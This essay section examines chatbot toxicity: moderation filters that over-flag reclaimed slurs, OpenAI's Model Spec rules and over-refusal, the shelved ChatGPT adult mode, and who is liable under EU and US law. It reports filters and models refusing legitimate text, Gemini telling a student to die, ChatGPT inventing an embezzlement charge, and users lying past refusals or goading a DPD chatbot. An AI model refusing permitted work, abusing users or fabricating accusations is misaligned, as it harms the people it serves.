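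Filters can also silence the people they are supposed to protect. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) sent more than five million queries to five commercial moderation services, including OpenAI's. The services too often flagged reclaimed slurs, arguments against hatred, and posts about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people. They also missed hatred that didn't name its target, especially when aimed at LGBTQIA+ people.

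Newer tools haven't solved this. *Policy Over Purpose* (November 2026) tested four general language models and four moderation systems on uses of three slurs that members of the affected communities had labelled as friendly or hostile. None reliably agreed with the communities, and all did worst on language that Black people had reclaimed. The moderation systems had little advantage over the general models. The study argues that publishing a filter's rules makes its mistakes easier to correct, but that defining reclaimed language in those rules can't give the filter the judgement to recognise it.

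These two studies tested filters on text written by people. The same faults would matter in ChatGPT if a filter blocked its replies to a user who wrote in this way, or if the model avoided the user's subject.

### What OpenAI's rules allow

OpenAI's Model Spec gives each rule a level of authority, which is meant to help prevent both abuse and over-refusal. Nobody can override a root rule in a conversation. The next three levels are rules that OpenAI, the outside developer and the user can change, in that order. Guidelines are weakest, because the context alone can change them. The table follows the October 2025 version. OpenAI lists no change to these rules in its summaries of later updates, the last on 18 August 2026.

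| Subject | Default rule | Who can change it in a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content involving minors | Never produce it, even in fiction or translation | Nobody |
| Hateful content about protected groups | No slurs, insults or dehumanising language, but critical or educational discussion may quote it | Nobody |
| Erotica and extreme gore | Only in suitable contexts, such as science, history, news or art | OpenAI |
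| Abuse of an individual | No gratuitous insults or harassment | A developer or user who gives an explicit instruction |
| Profanity | Only where clearly appropriate | A developer or user, including through tone or subject |

The difference between the last two rows matters in a quarrel. If a user swears at ChatGPT, it can treat that as permission to swear, but it needs an explicit instruction before it can insult the user. OpenAI's rules therefore prohibit the behaviour that Tantucci and Culpeper think human-like conversation requires, though the company's models don't always comply.

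*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version of the spec, says that when two instructions have the same authority, an explicit one takes precedence over an implied one, and otherwise the later one takes precedence. Someone who asks for a foul-mouthed gym coach can therefore ask it, later in the same conversation, to stop swearing.

Several of OpenAI's rules are meant to keep ChatGPT from refusing too often. ChatGPT should usually translate, summarise or classify offensive text that the user supplies, and OpenAI mentions content moderation as a legitimate reason for such requests. The company argues that this adds little risk because the user already has the text. ChatGPT may not add anything worse. OpenAI also considers it a mistake to refuse a request for a paragraph arguing that "conversion therapy", which tries to change people's sexuality or gender identity,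 is harmful. A filter that only looked for sensitive words might well block that request.

OpenAI says it keeps the fixed rules few because it doesn't want to decide broad moral questions for everybody. It can't avoid this entirely, since someone has to decide which groups are protected. For example, OpenAI wants ChatGPT to refuse to write a roommate advertisement that excludes white people but to agree to write one that excludes parents. Many people would accept that distinction, but it is still a moral judgement by OpenAI.

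### The dispute over adult content

The rule about erotica has caused the most public argument. After OpenAI published its first Model Spec in May 2024, many users and developers asked for a "grown-up mode". In October 2025 Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow verified adults to have erotic conversations, on the principle of "treat adult users like adults". OpenAI planned to launch the feature that December, then postponed it to early 2026. In March 2026 it shelved the plan indefinitely, as described in The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which relies on a Financial Times report. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed the project was "on hold", according to Business Today's *OpenAI shelves erotic chatbot plans indefinitely amid safety fears, investor pushback* (2026).

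The case for an adult mode in ChatGPT is that sexual fiction is legal, adults can buy it in any bookshop, and refusing to write it treats them like children. OpenAI's advisers on well-being unanimously opposed the plan, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*. They feared that users would become unhealthily attached to the chatbot, and one warned of a "sexy suicide coach". Some staff thought the project didn't fit the company's mission, and some investors thought the profit would be too small to justify the risk to OpenAI's reputation.

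OpenAI also faced a technical problem. It had trained its models to avoid sexual content. The Next Web reports that when engineers retrained them on data that included it, the models also produced scenes of illegal acts that were hard to filter out. This resembles the experiments in which models trained to give one narrow kind of bad answer began to give other kinds, although nobody has shown that the cause was the same.

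The age check for ChatGPT's adult mode was also not accurate enough. The Decoder reports that it mistook about 12% of minors for adults. With about 100 million users under 18 each week, that would give 12 million children access to the adult mode. OpenAI could reduce this number by treating every doubtful case as a child, but more adults would then get the teenage version. If the check misjudged 10% of roughly 800 million adult users, 80 million adults would be affected.

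These objections are much stronger against a chatbot that plays the user's lover for months than against a single explicit short story. An adult who wants a love scene for a novel is unlikely to become dependent on it, and can mention the novel in the request. OpenAI could therefore allow explicit fiction without allowing chatbots to act as lovers, though it would still need a better age check.

OpenAI now wants long-term research on sexual chats and emotional attachment before it decides on an adult mode for ChatGPT. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), a Brazilian newspaper article, reported on 6 September that the mode still had no launch date and that the old restrictions still applied.

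### Who is responsible

A toxic reply usually has more than one cause. The developer trained the model, a business may have written the system prompt, and the user wrote the request. It seems fair to hold each of them responsible for what they could have foreseen and prevented.

In some cases, responsibility is easy to assign. When Gemini told a student who was using it for homework to die, he had done nothing to provoke it, so Google was responsible. If a user asks ChatGPT for taunts, lies to get past its refusal, and sends the result to a classmate, the user bears most of the blame. OpenAI takes this view of a shop owner who asks how to deter shoplifters and then uses the answer to steal, calling it "human misuse rather than AI misbehavior".

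That phrase can excuse too much, because a company with 900 million weekly users can predict that some of them will lie, even if it can't predict which ones. A 13-year-old who falsely says that a question about drugs is for a school presentation has misused ChatGPT, but OpenAI could easily have foreseen that kind of lie.

Businesses that build on a model also choose some of the risks. In January 2024 a customer got the chatbot of the delivery company DPD to swear and to write a poem criticizing the company. The customer wanted this and nobody was hurt, but DPD had released the chatbot to the public. DPD blamed a system update and switched off that part of the service. If a firm instructs its chatbot to be abusive and it insults customers, the firm is more to blame than the developer, who followed the firm's instructions. The developer still shares the blame if the insults are racist, because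 it promises in its own rules that no business can switch off the protection against racist abuse.

The defence that a chatbot acted on its own deserves little sympathy. Air Canada made a similar argument after its chatbot gave a grieving passenger wrong advice about a discount. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and ordered the airline to pay. California has gone further with a law called AB 316. Since 1 January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself in court by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

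### What the law requires

The main laws on chatbots deal with deception, manipulation, danger to children and serious injury, so most insults and nearly all swearing remain lawful.

The EU's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Since 2 February 2025 it has banned AI systems that manipulate or deceive people, or exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or poverty, in ways that distort their behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm. The ban might cover a chatbot that used a lonely teenager's affection to keep them from seeking help, but it wouldn't cover a single nasty reply.

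Developers of general-purpose models have had further duties since 2 August 2025, and those with the most powerful models must assess and reduce risks to society as a whole. The European Commission's code of practice, published to help them comply, includes harmful manipulation among those risks, but not bad language. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Since the same date, companies must also make sure people know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious.

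California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers chatbots that give human-like answers, can meet a user's social needs and can keep up a relationship over several conversations, but not bots used only for customer service. ChatGPT arguably fits this description, especially when it remembers earlier chats.

An operator must have and publish a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and must refer users at risk to a crisis service. For users it knows to be minors, it must disclose that the chatbot is an AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit images and suggestions. Someone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. From July 2027, operators must send the state an annual report on crisis referrals.

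On 13 October 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 243, which requires companies to take precautions but not to prove that their chatbots will never fail. The same day, he vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have kept companion chatbots from children unless the chatbots could not foreseeably encourage self-harm, sexual conduct or other dangers. Newsom objected that rules this broad could amount to a ban on minors using such products.

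The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. A company could also break the law by advertising a chatbot as safe for teenagers when it knows otherwise. On 11 September 2025 the FTC ordered OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet, xAI, Snap, Instagram and the company behind Character.AI to explain how they test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children. It did so under a power to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. That December, attorneys general from dozens of states and territories warned AI companies that sycophantic and delusional replies might violate state law.

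It is still unclear when a company has to pay damages for what its chatbot writes. Section 230, a US law from 1996, protects websites from most lawsuits over what other people post. A chatbot composes its own replies, so the protection may not apply. However, a company could argue that the words ultimately come from its users and from other people's web pages.

In the most relevant defamation case, ChatGPT made up an accusation of embezzlement against the radio host Mark Walters and repeated it to a journalist. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. The journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong and soon found out the claim was false, and Walters couldn't show that OpenAI was at fault or that he had suffered any loss. Someone whose employer believed such a claim and fired them would have a stronger case.

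Plaintiffs alleging physical harm have had more success arguing that a chatbot is a defective product. In the Florida case against Character.AI, the judge allowed such claims to proceed and said she was not ready, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the US Constitution. The case settled, so no higher court reviewed her ruling.

The EU has settled part of the question. Its new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026. People injured by a defect in a product sold after that date, including those who suffer medically recognised psychological harm, can claim compensation without proving that the company was careless. The directive doesn't cover hurt feelings, discrimination or a damaged reputation, so it will help very few people whose only complaint is that a chatbot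 was rude.
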